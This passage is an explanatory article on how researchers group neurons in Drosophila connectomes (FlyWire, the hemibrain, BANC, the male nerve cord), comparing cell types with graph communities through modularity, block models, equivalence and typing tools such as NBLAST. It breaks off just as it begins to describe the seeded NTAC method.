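# Cell types and graph communities as units of analysis in fly connectomes

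## What are the candidate units in a fly wiring diagram?

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. The adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, is the most complex animal whose whole brain researchers have mapped this way. In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) count 139,255 neurons and around 15.1 million connections between them in FlyWire, the map of one female fly's brain. A graph of that size is too large to study cell by cell, so researchers group the neurons and analyze the groups.

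Most researchers who study fly wiring diagrams sort neurons into cell types, which are groups of neurons with similar shapes, connections or both. Cell types are meant to be the finest groups that recur in every brain of the species. Other researchers use an algorithm to partition the wiring diagram into modules, usually sets of neurons that connect to one another more densely than chance would predict. The two methods can group the same neuron with very different neurons, which raises the question of which grouping has explained more about how fly circuits work. Researchers who study the internal workings of AI networks face a similar choice between single artificial neurons and larger or more abstract units. The fly is a useful comparison because biologists can check a proposed unit in a living animal.

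### From tissue to graph

A neuron receives signals on some of its branches and passes signals on from others. At a synapse, one neuron releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which a neighbouring neuron detects. Fly neurons keep their cell bodies in a rind around the outside of the brain. A single fibre runs inward from each cell body and branches in the interior, where the synapses are. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) lists several differences from vertebrate brains, two of which matter for reading a wiring diagram. First, a release site in a fly usually faces the branches of several receiving cells at once, so one site yields several synapses. Second, fly synapses vary little in size, so a strong connection has many synapses, whereas a strong connection in a mammal may have larger ones.

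Because of that uniformity, researchers can use a synapse count as a rough measure of strength, though Scheffer and colleagues concede that it is not a true measure of how strongly one cell drives another. An edge is the connection from one neuron, or one cell type, to another, and its weight is its number of synapses. In FlyWire, the cell type LHCENT3 connects to the type LHAV3g2 through 30 synapses on the left side of the brain and 23 on the right, so the same edge has two weights in a single animal. Schlegel and colleagues estimate that reconstruction errors alone could produce a gap of that size.

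The counts come from electron microscopy, which resolves the thinnest branches of a neuron. A team fixes and stains a brain, removes it in very thin layers and takes an image of each. Software aligns the images into a volume and segments it, grouping the points that belong to the same cell. Google's connectomics team does this with flood-filling networks, which are neural networks that start at one pixel and work outward to every other pixel of the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Other software detects synapses as pairs of points, one on the sending side and one on the receiving side. Segmentation makes mistakes, so people proofread the result, which takes most of the labour. Scheffer and colleagues report more than 50 person-years of proofreading. They reduced 26 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) to a graph of about 25,000 nodes and 3 million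 edges, which takes up 26 megabytes, including the brain region of each connection.

The graph leaves out more than half of the synapses in FlyWire's brain. Of around 130 million, only 54.5 million run between two proofread neurons (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*). The loss is mainly on the receiving side. In the paper's 2023 preprint, which has the same title, 92.3% of sending sites were attached to a neuron but only 43.9% of receiving sites, most of which sit on fine twigs that got less proofreading. Because detection errors also remain, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues counted two neurons as connected only if they shared at least five synapses. Schlegel and colleagues include edges with only one synapse, so an edge in one analysis may not exist in another.

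The hemibrain images also do not reveal electrical junctions between neurons, and they give no obvious indication of whether a synapse excites or inhibits its target. These gaps affect every grouping of the neurons. To determine whether synapses are excitatory or inhibitory, later projects rely on a separate model that predicts which transmitter each neuron releases.

### Five maps

The hemibrain, which Scheffer and colleagues published in 2020, covers about half of one female's central brain. It includes the circuits for learned responses to smells and for navigation, but little of the optic lobes, the large visual areas. Its border cuts through many cells. FlyWire covers the whole brain of a different female, including both optic lobes and the suboesophageal zone, where taste signals arrive. Neither map includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord, so the neurons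 that carry commands from the brain towards the legs and wings are cut off at the neck.

Two newer datasets have an intact neck. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, October 2025) described the central nervous system of a male, brain and cord together, after about 44 person-years of proofreading. The journal version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues), followed in September 2026. By then the count of cell types had risen slightly, from 11,691 to the 11,710 reported in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the project.

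The other is the connectome of a female's brain and nerve cord (BANC), from Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. They expected about 160,000 neurons and had proofread 155,916 of them at least roughly. Most of BANC's type labels come from matching its neurons to earlier maps, so the dataset is not an independent attempt at typing. In BANC, 18% of synapses have an identified cell at both ends, compared with 40.1% on a similar measure in the male preprint. Unlike FlyWire, both datasets lack the lamina (the outermost layer of the optic lobe) and the ocellar ganglion, which serves the small simple eyes on top of the head.

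In *The connectome of an insect brain*, Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) mapped the brain of a fly in its first larval stage, with about 548,000 synapses. They derived 93 cell types from connections alone. These types are far coarser than the adult ones, so the last column of the table does not measure the same thing in every row.

| Dataset | Animal | Coverage | Neurons | Cell types | Source |
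|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain (2020) | Adult female | About half of the central brain | About 25,000 | 5,620 | Scheffer and colleagues; types from Schlegel and colleagues |
| Larva (2023) | First-stage larva | Brain | 3,016 | 93 | Winding and colleagues |
| FlyWire (2024) | Adult female | Whole brain | 139,255 | 8,453 | Dorkenwald and colleagues; types from Schlegel and colleagues |
| Male central nervous system (preprint, 2025) | Adult male | Brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | 11,691 | Berg and colleagues |
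| BANC (2026) | Adult female | Brain and nerve cord | 155,916 | Labels for 147,846 neurons, mostly matched to earlier maps | Bates and colleagues |

### One neuron at several scales

An analyst can divide a fly wiring diagram into single neurons, cell types, hemilineages, modules or neuropils, listed here roughly from smallest to largest. The DA1 lPN, a neuron of the fly's sense of smell, illustrates how much depends on the choice of unit. It is a projection neuron (PN), which carries signals from one brain region to others. It receives odour signals in DA1, a compartment of the antennal lobe. Its axon runs to the mushroom body, which the fly needs for learning about odours, and to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses to them.

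A single DA1 lPN cell is one node in the graph, with its own list of partners and weights, and a full description of FlyWire consists of 139,255 such lists. The name "DA1 lPN" refers to a cell type, whose members are similar enough in shape and partners for an analyst to merge them into one node. It is one of 58 types among the about 130 projection neurons that carry smell information to the mushroom body.

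Schlegel and colleagues put cell type at the bottom of a four-level hierarchy, below flow, superclass and class. Flow describes whether a neuron brings signals into the brain, takes them out or, like the DA1 lPN, lies wholly inside it. Superclass splits the three flows into nine groups, including sensory neurons, descending neurons (from brain to nerve cord) and the 32,388 neurons intrinsic to the central brain, one of which is the DA1 lPN. Class is a looser label that preserves groupings from the older literature, and the DA1 lPN's class is the antennal lobe projection neurons. Every neuron in FlyWire has a flow and a superclass. In the central brain, 98% have a cell type but only 43% have a class, largely because past research favoured some regions over others.

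A hemilineage is a group of neurons related by descent. Around 120 stem cells on each side of the brain generate nearly all of the central brain's neurons. The offspring of one stem cell typically form two hemilineages, whose neurons differ markedly in shape and may differ in transmitter. Neurons in the same hemilineage usually release the same fast-acting transmitter and send their fibres through the brain in one bundle. Schlegel and colleagues identified 183 hemilineages, which include 88% of central brain neurons. Most have between 60 and 282 neurons across the two hemispheres, though one has 30 and another, which makes cells for the mushroom body, has 1,335. The number of neurons in a hemilineage differs by only about 3% between left and right, so development controls it closely.

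A hemilineage is bigger than most cell types, but it is not another level of the hierarchy. Berg and colleagues record it as a separate annotation, alongside a neuron's position and superclass. Neurons within a hemilineage can also differ in shape. Schlegel and colleagues divided the hemilineages by shape into 528 subgroups, still far fewer than the number of cell types.

Modules group the DA1 lPN with different neurons. Winding and colleagues explain why with the example of the larva's olfactory projection neurons, which work as parallel channels into the brain and can have similar partners while making few connections with one another. A method that looks for similar connections will therefore group them. An algorithm that looks for dense mutual connections is unlikely to, and may well put a projection neuron with the cells it sends signals to or receives them from. Modules also have no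 fixed size, since the analyst can choose a coarser or finer partition.

A neuropil, such as the antennal lobe, is an anatomically defined region in which neurons form synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues divide the fly brain into 78 neuropils and derive a map of the projections between them, which they call a projectome. The DA1 lPN spans more than one neuropil. In the projectome, it contributes to the links that leave the antennal lobe, merged with every other neuron that takes the same route. Neuropils therefore group synapses by location, whereas a cell type or a module is a set of whole neurons.

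### Four tests for a unit

To call one of these units more explanatory than another can mean at least four things:

1. The unit recurs in other brains.
2. It shortens the description of the wiring while keeping what matters.
3. It predicts neural activity or behaviour.
4. An experimenter can act on it and see a specific effect.

The first test, whether a unit recurs in other animals, matters because each connectome comes from one animal. Schlegel and colleagues ask whether FlyWire represents the species or is a unique "snowflake". Berg and colleagues call cell types "the fundamental unit of conservation across brains", and Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment*, treat sorting neurons into types as necessary before any comparison of connectomes. Types have some advantage on this test, because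 checking whether a module recurs generally requires matching its neurons to those in a second brain, and researchers usually match them by type.

In their preprint, Dorkenwald and colleagues redrew FlyWire as a graph with one node for each superclass. This graph is enough to show that 55% of the synaptic input to the central brain comes from the visual system and only 18% from sensory neurons outside it, which surprised Schlegel and colleagues. But it doesn't separate the DA1 lPN from the other neurons of the central brain. A graph of cell types has 8,453 nodes, roughly one for every 16 neurons. The reduction is much smaller for many types. Of those that Schlegel and colleagues matched between FlyWire and the hemibrain, 59% have a single neuron in each hemisphere, so grouping them by type only pairs left with right. How much detail an analyst can discard depends on the question, so a claim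 to have kept "what matters" means little until someone specifies what that is.

*Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, a study of a male nerve cord, identifies communities of neurons "putatively linked" to walking, to flight steering and power, and to coordinated action of wings and legs. Bates and colleagues similarly find that the neurons running up and down the neck fall into "behaviour-centric modules", which they associate with escape, feeding, reproduction and locomotion. Testing these proposed links requires evidence from outside the wiring, such as recordings from the neurons or observations of the animal, to compare with what each grouping predicts.

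Flies are unusually convenient for intervention experiments because geneticists have built large libraries of driver lines, strains in which a chosen gene switches on in only a limited set of cells. Laboratories can use these lines to activate or silence those cells. *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons* lists behaviours that depend on single descending neurons or small groups of them: turning (DNa02), walking backwards (the "moonwalker" neurons) and escape (the giant fibres). Intervention tests favour small units, because a driver line that reaches one or a few types suits a hypothesis about a type, while a module may contain many types that no single line covers. If nobody has shown a clean effect from activating a module, the limits of the tools may be the reason.

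A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. Neuropils recur in every normal fly and greatly shorten the description, but they are too coarse to predict what a DA1 lPN will do. Single neurons can be specific enough but fail to recur from fly to fly. Kenyon cells, the principal neurons of the mushroom body, represent odour identity through sparse activity, so recording from individual cells can be informative. But Schlegel and colleagues count 2,597 of them on the right side of FlyWire and 1,917 in the hemibrain, so at least 680 of the FlyWire cells have no one-to-one counterpart in the hemibrain.

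## Why do shared partners and dense links give different groups?

Neurons can play the same part in a circuit without connecting to one another, as many do in the fly's visual system. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* (Matsliah, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how photoreceptors behind the eye's roughly 800 facets connect to roughly 800 L1 cells, which connect to about 800 Mi1 cells. An analyst could sort these cells into columns, each with its own photoreceptors, L1 and Mi1, which keeps connected cells together. Sorting them instead into three types that run across all the columns groups cells that have the same kinds of partner, and requires different mathematics.

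### Modularity: counting links inside groups

Modularity (Q) is a score for a proposed division of a graph into groups. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, defined it as the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if links ignored the groups. For a graph without directions or weights, the formula is:

Q = sum over groups of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

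Here m is the number of links in the whole graph, L is the number with both ends inside the group, and d is the sum of the degrees (numbers of links) of the group's nodes. L/m is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second term is roughly the share expected if every link were cut in half and the halves rejoined at random. Of the 2m halves, d belong to the group, so the chance that both halves of a new link belong to it is about (d/2m)². In a connectome, synapse counts can replace link counts throughout.

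Putting every node in a single group gives a Q of 0. Q is always below 1, and it is negative when groups contain fewer links than expected by chance. *Maximizing Modularity is hard*, by Brandes, Delling and colleagues, points out that the two terms conflict, because larger groups contain more links but also have a larger penalty. The paper also proves that finding the best division is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm can find it for every graph unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is wrong. In practice, software looks for a good division and may miss the best one.

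Newman and Girvan report typical Q values of 0.3 to 0.7 for networks with strong communities, but random graphs can also score well, so a high Q alone is weak evidence of communities. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) report in *Modularity and random graphs* that the best Q of a large random graph is close to 1 when nodes average one link or fewer. In denser graphs, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the average degree. The right comparison is therefore with the best division of a random graph. Comparing with random divisions of the real graph is misleading because they score below zero on average, so almost any division looks good beside them.

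McDiarmid and Skerman also show that the score is more stable than the groups. Deleting 1% of a graph's links changes its best Q by less than 0.02, but adding or removing a single link can change whether two sets of nodes belong in the same group. This matters for connectomes because reconstruction misses many synapses and analysts disagree about how many synapses make a connection.

Maximising modularity can also merge small groups even when they are obvious, a problem called the resolution limit. *Resolution limit in community detection*, by Fortunato and Barthélemy, gives the example of 30 sets of five nodes arranged in a ring. Every node connects to all the others in its set, and a single link joins each set to the next. Treating each set as a group gives Q = 0.876, but merging neighbouring sets into pairs gives 0.888, so maximising Q gives the wrong groups. This happens because the chance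 term depends on m, the number of links in the whole graph. Two equal groups joined by one link, with one further link each to the rest of the graph, score better merged if each has fewer than about √(m/2) internal links. With FlyWire's 15.1 million connections, that threshold is around 2,700 links, more than there are in a set of 70 neurons that all connect to one another. Real groups have many more outside links, which can push the threshold higher. Some versions of modularity add a parameter that favours smaller or larger groups, but *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) found that often no value recovered the groups built into test graphs. Researchers have applied another attempted remedy, a density-weighted form of modularity, to the hemibrain.

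### Equivalence: the same partners, or partners of the same types

Two neurons are structurally equivalent if they receive input from exactly the same neurons and send output to exactly the same neurons. The idea comes from sociology, where Lorrain and White used it in 1971 to describe people with identical ties. *Towards Understanding and Evaluating Structural Node Embeddings* (2021) notes that structural equivalence rarely holds in real networks, and that equivalent nodes are never more than two links apart, since they share their neighbours. Two L1 cells on opposite sides of the eye are not equivalent if each connects only within its own column. A neuron on the left of the brain and its counterpart on the right are not equivalent either if each has partners only on its own side.

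Under a looser standard, two neurons belong to the same type if their partners are of the same types, even if the individual partners differ. *Axiomatic Ranking of Network Role Similarity* (2011) distinguishes two versions. In an equitable partition, neurons of the same type must match in how many partners they have in each type, including their own. Regular equivalence only requires partners of the same types, so a neuron with one partner of type b can match a neuron with ten.

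Regular equivalence ignores the number of connections, which makes it too easy to satisfy. *Role Discovery in Networks* (2014) notes that a graph may have many valid groupings under regular equivalence. If direction is ignored and every neuron has at least one partner, a single group containing the whole brain is valid. Methods for typing fly neurons therefore count partners, or the synapses shared with them. Below, "type-level equivalence" means the version with counts.

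### The block model: one probability for each pair of groups

A block model is a statistical model in which the chance of a connection between two neurons depends only on their groups. With two groups, a and b, it has one probability for connections within a, one for connections within b and one for connections between a and b. If the model includes direction, connections from a to b and from b to a have separate probabilities.

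To score a grouping, an analyst sets each probability to the fraction of possible links that exist, then calculates how likely the model is to produce the observed graph. The logarithm of that likelihood is at most 0, and values closer to 0 mean a better fit. The calculation doesn't require groups to be dense inside. *Stochastic blockmodels and community structure in networks* (Karrer and Newman, 2010) lists several patterns the model can represent, including separate communities, a core with a periphery, and groups that connect only to other groups.

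The block model is a softer version of structural equivalence. Two neurons in the same group must have the same chance of connecting to each possible partner, but their actual partners can differ. In the model's plain form, all the neurons in a group should have about the same number of links, so in graphs where some nodes have far more links than others, it tends to sort nodes by how many links they have. Karrer and Newman's degree-corrected version gives each node its own parameter for that number, so the groups can capture other patterns in the connections.

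### Example 1: two parallel chains

Six neurons in two chains, a1→b1→c1 and a2→b2→c2, represent the visual system's column arrangement reduced to two columns. One way to group them is by chain, and the other is by type, which pairs a1 with a2, b1 with b2 and c1 with c2.

If we ignore direction, the graph has m = 4 links. Each chain contains L = 2 of them, and its degrees sum to d = 4, so it contributes 2/4 − (4/8)² = 0.25. The two chains together give Q = 0.5. In the grouping by type, no link falls inside any group, so only the penalty terms remain. The a and c groups each have d = 2 and contribute −(2/8)² = −0.0625, while the b group has d = 4 and contributes −0.25. The total is Q = −0.375.

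When direction is ignored, the plain block model also gives a higher likelihood for grouping by chain than for grouping by type. Each chain has three possible pairs, two of them linked, which gives a log-likelihood of 2 ln(2/3) + ln(1/3), or about −1.9. Pairs in different chains never link, so the model predicts them perfectly and they add nothing to the total, which is about −3.8 for both chains. In the grouping by type, two of the four possible a–b pairs are linked, and so are two of the four possible b–c pairs. The best the model can do is assign each of those eight pairs a link probability of 1/2, which gives a total of 8 ln(1/2), or about −5.5.

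| Score for example 1 | Direction | By chain | By type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Ignored | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| Modularity, directed form | Kept | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Plain block model (log-likelihood) | Ignored | −3.8 | −5.5 |
| Plain block model (log-likelihood) | Kept | −7.6 | −5.5 |
| Degree-corrected block model (bits) | Ignored | 1 | 1 |

Keeping the direction of links reverses the ranking of the two groupings under the block model but not under modularity. The block model's penalty for the chain grouping doubles because knowing that two neurons share a chain doesn't reveal which one sends the signal. Their types do reveal it, since every link between a and b runs from a to b. The degree-corrected score measures how much the group at one end of a link reveals about the group at the other end. By that measure the groupings tie at one bit each, even without direction.

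This reversal depends on the number of chains, however. With three parallel chains and direction kept, the plain block model scores the two groupings equally, at about −11.5. With four, the chain grouping scores higher again, at −15.3 compared with −18.0. But it then has four groups while the other grouping has three, and splitting groups never makes a block model fit worse. Analysts usually penalize extra groups for this reason, and the choice of penalty could determine which grouping scores higher here.

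The block model fits the types poorly because it assumes every a neuron is equally likely to connect to every b neuron, so it cannot represent the rule that each a neuron has exactly one b partner. Type-level equivalence captures that rule. Each a neuron sends one link to a b neuron, each b neuron receives one from an a neuron and sends one to a c neuron, and each c neuron receives one from a b neuron. The three types fit exactly, however many chains there are.

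They can be recovered only if direction is kept, however. Without it, each a or c neuron has one b partner and nothing else, so counting partners puts all the a and c neurons in one group and the b neurons in another. Structural equivalence does even worse. With direction kept, it puts each of the six neurons in its own group, because no two have the same partners. Without direction, it groups a1 with c1, since both connect only to b1. Ignoring direction can therefore group neurons at the start of a pathway with those at its end.

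### Example 2: shared targets

Now let a1 and a2 both connect to b1 and b2. There are again four links, all between types. Each type has L = 0 and d = 4, so each contributes −(4/8)² and grouping by type gives Q = −0.5.

Yet no grouping could describe this graph better than the a and b groups do. Every a neuron links to every b neuron and there are no other links, so the block model sets each probability to 1 or 0 and reproduces the graph with certainty, giving a log-likelihood of 0, the maximum. The two a neurons are also structurally equivalent, as are the two b neurons. In this example, the strict standard, the looser one and the block model all give the same types.

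Modularity offers no useful alternative. McDiarmid and Skerman note that the highest possible modularity score, Q, is 0 for any graph like this one, in which every node connects to all the nodes outside its own group and none inside it. Putting all four neurons in a single group gives this score. *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) suggests that a strongly negative score may indicate groups with few links inside them and many between them.

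The problem extends beyond toy graphs. If every node has at least one link, each group in the division with the highest Q is connected and has at least two nodes. A cell type whose members don't connect to one another can therefore never be a module, however good the search algorithm is. Many fly types may fail this condition, because a type with one neuron in each hemisphere could be a module only if those two neurons connected to each other.

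People maximize modularity to find neurons that connect mostly among themselves, and compare partners to find neurons that hold the same position in the wiring. In both examples, a1 and a2 hold the same position but have no link between them, so there is no reason to expect a module-finding method to group them. A module that cuts across cell types is not alone evidence of a mistake in the modules or the types. Either can still be wrong by its own standard, as when the resolution limit hides an obvious group or missing synapses make two neurons of one type look different.

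Real wiring contains both patterns. In *Diversity of meso-scale architecture in human and non-human connectomes*, Betzel, Medaglia and Bassett (2017) applied modularity and a weighted block model to data from fruit flies, mice, rats, macaques and humans. They scored each group by the density of links inside it, minus its highest density of links to any other group. In every species, the block model's groups tended to score lower than modularity's. In the human data, about 75% of brain regions still belonged to a set of groups with denser links inside than between. The nodes in these networks are brain regions, so the networks can't show how often individual fly neurons follow either pattern.

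One can also use the two ideas in sequence. Lyzinski, Tang and colleagues (2015), in *Community Detection and Classification in Hierarchical Stochastic Blockmodels*, first search for densely connected subgraphs and then test which of them have statistically similar wiring. In example 1, this approach would find the two chains and then identify them as copies of one circuit. In a partly reconstructed fly connectome, the method found two repeated patterns. Its guarantees assume that links are denser within subgraphs than between them, so they do not cover example 2.

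### Counting partners by type before the types exist

Type-level equivalence has a circular definition. To count an L1 cell's Mi1 partners, an analyst must already know which cells are Mi1, but the inputs from L1 help to define Mi1. A cell's features therefore change whenever the groups change. Schwartzman, Jourdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Connectivity Is All You Need* that this rules out standard clustering methods, which assume that each item's features stay fixed.

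Repeating the count can break the circle. *Dimension Reduction via Colour Refinement* (2013) describes a procedure that needs no types to begin with:

1. Give every neuron the same label.
2. Count each neuron's partners under each label, keeping inputs and outputs separate if direction matters.
3. Split any group whose members have different counts.
4. Repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

In example 1 this takes one round of splitting, because the a neurons have only outputs, the c neurons have only inputs, and the b neurons have one of each. If each chain had a fourth neuron, d, the first round would leave b and c together, since both would have one input and one output. The second round would separate them, because b receives its input from an a neuron and c does not. Each round uses the groups from the previous one, and the procedure always ends with the smallest number of groups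 that meet the standard exactly.

Requiring neurons of the same type to have equal synapse counts doesn't work on a real brain. Even the left and right copies of one edge can differ in weight, as the edge from LHCENT3 to LHAV3g2 does in FlyWire, so this rule would put the two sides in different types. Schwartzman and colleagues note that, because of biological variation and reconstruction errors, it would produce almost as many groups as neurons. Practical methods therefore accept approximate matches, but someone has to decide how much difference to tolerate or how many types to expect, so the same wiring can give more than one grouping.

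For the visual system, Matsliah and colleagues started from provisional types that human analysts had defined by shape. They described each cell by its synapse counts with every type, split or merged types according to those counts, and repeated the process. When they later reassigned each cell to the type with the closest profile of counts, almost every cell kept its type. This shows that the types are consistent with one another, but a wrong set of types can also be consistent. In example 1, if direction is ignored, the merged group of a and c neurons would pass the same check perfectly. Information not used in the grouping, such as the wiring of a second brain, is better evidence.

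## How were neurons sorted into thousands of cell types?

Sorting neurons by the types of their partners is circular, but an analyst can avoid this by starting from other evidence about which neurons are alike. For most of the fly brain, researchers first grouped neurons that had similar shapes and occupied the same part of the brain, then used connections to check the groups and sometimes divide them. In the optic lobes, where neurons of one type are scattered across the visual field, they had to rely much more on connections.

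### The hemibrain: descent, then shape, then wiring

Fewer than 20% of the hemibrain's types appeared in earlier literature, so Scheffer and colleagues had to define most of them. They first sorted neurons by descent, using the fibre bundles that related cells share. They found 192 bundles among 15,752 neurons on the right side, then looked for types within each bundle. As a result, neurons from different stem cells usually belong to different types even if they look almost identical. They made four exceptions, including one for Kenyon cells, which come from four near-identical stem cells.

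Within a bundle, the team clustered neurons by shape using NBLAST, a program that Costa and colleagues published in 2016. Schlegel and colleagues describe how it compares neuron A with neuron B:

1. Reduce each neuron to a set of points along its branches, and record which way the branch runs at each point.
2. For each point on A, find the nearest point on B.
3. Score each pair of points by how close they are and how nearly parallel the two branches run.
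4. Add up the scores.

Two neurons score well only if they lie in the same place, so NBLAST measures position as well as form. The score also depends on which neuron is compared to the other. If a short neuron runs alongside part of a long one, every point on the short neuron has a close neighbour, but most points on the long one don't. Schlegel and colleagues usually keep the lower of the two scores, which stops such a pair from being counted as a match.

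Some neurons look alike but connect differently. PEN1 and PEN2, two neurons of the central complex (the fly's navigation centre), have very similar shapes but quite distinct inputs, and earlier work had found that their activity differs too. Scheffer and colleagues built a second program, CBLAST, to find such differences. It treats two neurons as similar if they distribute their inputs and outputs in similar ways across cell types. Because this requires existing types, CBLAST starts from provisional groups based on shape, on the brain regions where each neuron has its inputs and outputs, or on both. A person then inspects a plot of the clusters, looks up the partners of any doubtful neuron, corrects the groups and reruns the program, repeating the process until the groups stop changing.

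Scheffer and colleagues considered block models and other graph-clustering methods but found their results hard to interpret. Most of those methods also gave experts no easy way to guide the grouping, and they could not represent the brain's left-right symmetry. Having experts guide CBLAST helps with noisy and incomplete data, but it makes the types harder for another laboratory to reproduce. The team acknowledged that the exact boundary between types "remains inherently subjective".

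The rules for combining evidence from shape and connections gave priority to shape. Neurons with distinguishable shapes went into separate morphology types even if their connections were similar. Neurons with nearly identical shapes but different connections became separate connectivity types within one morphology type, with names such as FB2F_a and FB2F_b. People then reviewed the results by checking each neuron against types with similar scores.

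Scheffer and colleagues sorted 22,594 neurons into 5,229 morphology types, and dividing some of these by connectivity raised the total to 5,609. Schlegel and colleagues give slightly higher figures of 5,235 and 5,620, and they count 640 connectivity types. If those 640 replaced the morphology types they came from, connectivity divided only about 255 morphology types and left nearly 5,000 intact. Even this may overstate the effect of connectivity, because some of the divisions also reflect shape. The lateral horn accounts for 166 of the 380 types added in Scheffer and colleagues' count, and there the team also used letter suffixes for small differences in shape, to stay consistent with older names.

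### Splitting when in doubt

Taxonomists have long disagreed about whether to lump similar specimens together or split them. When Scheffer and colleagues could not tell whether similar neurons belonged to one type or two, they split them, because a wrong split seemed easier to correct. If later research shows that Type 1 and Type 2 are the same, researchers can merge the labels, and an earlier study of Type 1 remains valid for part of the merged type. But if a lumped type turns out to contain two, nobody can tell which one an earlier study examined.

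This argument works only if the wrong split left the true types whole or cut them into smaller groups. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 form one true type and neurons 3 and 4 another, but an analyst misled by a quirk of one brain has paired 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Merging the two labels gives a single group of four, so recovering the true types requires splitting both labels and regrouping the neurons. Schlegel and colleagues found that many hemibrain types needed this kind of recombination, and that about a third of the morphology types had no reliable match in FlyWire. They concluded that even experts may struggle to distinguish a conserved difference from individual variation when they have only one dataset.

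Some neurons may have no clear boundary between types. Schlegel and colleagues describe chains of similar types in which A resembles B, B resembles C and C resembles D, but A and D look quite different. Splitting the chain requires an arbitrary cut, while lumping it puts A and D in the same type. They thought lumping was the only reasonable choice without further evidence, but they made few such merges because these would have erased many types from what had become the standard catalogue.

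### FlyWire's central brain: matching, then joint clustering

Schlegel and colleagues started from the hemibrain catalogue when typing FlyWire's neurons. They warped the hemibrain's neurons into FlyWire's coordinates and ran NBLAST between them and the roughly 84,000 FlyWire neurons with branches in the same region. This gave a list of candidate hemibrain types for each FlyWire neuron. The team then viewed each neuron together with its candidates in 3D and accepted only the matches they were confident about.

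About 12% of the hemibrain types had no one-to-one match, in some cases because the hemibrain's border had cut off a branch that distinguished two types. To resolve these cases, Schlegel and colleagues compared connections across three hemispheres (the hemibrain and the two sides of FlyWire). They listed each neuron's synapse counts with every type already identified in all three, then calculated the cosine distance between the lists, which compares the proportion of synapses involving each type and ignores the total. This comparison depended on the earlier shape matching, which had supplied the shared types.

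Around 40% of central brain neurons still had no type. Some lay mostly or entirely outside the hemibrain's volume, and others had several plausible matches. The team clustered these neurons one hemilineage at a time, with the left and right sides together. The distance between two neurons was the sum of their NBLAST distance and their connectivity distance. This kind of clustering builds a tree that joins the most similar neurons first and ends with all neurons in one group, so the analyst has to decide where to cut the tree.

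Schlegel and colleagues cut the tree at the smallest clusters that contained neurons from every hemisphere in roughly equal numbers, then reviewed the clusters by eye. This produced about 3,200 new types in the central brain. Requiring balance avoids an arbitrary threshold and relies instead on the fact that most fly neurons have a counterpart on the other side. But it would miss a type that exists on only one side. Two sides of the same brain can also share a developmental quirk, so Schlegel and colleagues recommend using at least three hemispheres.

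The rule can justify splitting a type, as with the hemibrain type AOTU063. Each of the three hemispheres has six of these neurons, and clustering by shape puts all 18 in one group. Clustering by connections gives two groups, each with equal numbers from every hemisphere. A difference found in all three hemispheres is much less likely to be an accident of one brain than a difference found in the hemibrain alone.

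### The optic lobe: when shape stops working

NBLAST relies on neurons of the same type overlapping in space, but many types in the optic lobe tile the visual field, with one cell in each column. Two L1 cells on opposite sides of the eye have the same function but barely overlap, so NBLAST gives them a low score. An L1 cell may overlap far more with cells of other types in its own column. Schlegel and colleagues met the same problem in the central complex, where some types also form repeated columns, so they sorted one set of 357 columnar neurons into seven types by connectivity alone.

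Matsliah and colleagues used connectivity to sort about 38,500 neurons of FlyWire's right optic lobe into 227 types. With inputs and outputs counted separately, each cell's profile of synapse counts has 454 numbers. To compare two profiles, they used the weighted Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (sum of the smaller counts) / (sum of the larger counts)

Suppose one cell receives 20 synapses from type x and 10 from type y, while another receives 15 from x, 10 from y and 5 from z. The smaller counts for each type are 15, 10 and 0, which add up to 25. The larger counts are 20, 10 and 5, which add up to 35. The distance is 1 − 25/35, or about 0.29. Cells with identical counts have a distance of 0, and cells with no partner types in common have a distance of 1. Unlike cosine distance, Jaccard distance depends on the total number of synapses. If one cell has twice as many synapses as another with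 every partner type, their Jaccard distance is 0.5, but their cosine distance is 0.

The Tm5 cells, which run from the medulla to the lobula, two regions of the optic lobe, show why the counts were necessary. Three of the six types, Tm5a to Tm5c, correspond to types that earlier researchers had defined by molecular methods. The other three, Tm5d to Tm5f, have similar shapes but different connections, so an analyst who looked only at shape could easily have put them in one type.

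Repeated clustering often split the analysts' shape-based starting types, separating cells that they could not tell apart. In other cases it merged cells of different shapes into one type, which the hemibrain's rules did not allow. The label "connectivity-based" therefore fits the final optic-lobe types better than the hemibrain types.

Matsliah and colleagues checked the types by reassigning each cell to its closest type and by looking for short rules that could predict a cell's type from the presence of a few partner types. On average, five partner types were enough for an accurate prediction. The rules make it easier for a person to check a type, but both tests have the weakness of relying on the same wiring that was used to define the types.

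A second classification of the same optic lobe was much coarser. Schlegel and colleagues, working almost independently, assigned 35,567 of its neurons to 156 types. By their count, Matsliah and colleagues had assigned 37,345 neurons to 229 types. Much of the gap probably arose because Schlegel and colleagues concentrated on types that earlier work had described. The number of types a paper reports therefore depends partly on how hard its authors looked for new ones.

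### NTAC: typing from wiring alone

Schwartzman and colleagues tested how well their program, NTAC (Neuronal Type Assignment from Connectivity), could sort neurons into types using their connections, without any information about shape. The journal version of their paper appeared on 6 January 2026, according to JAIST (2026), the Japanese institute where Schwartzman works. The accuracy figures below come from the June 2025 preprint.

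The seeded version of NTAC needs some neurons, called seeds, whose types are already known. It works as follows:

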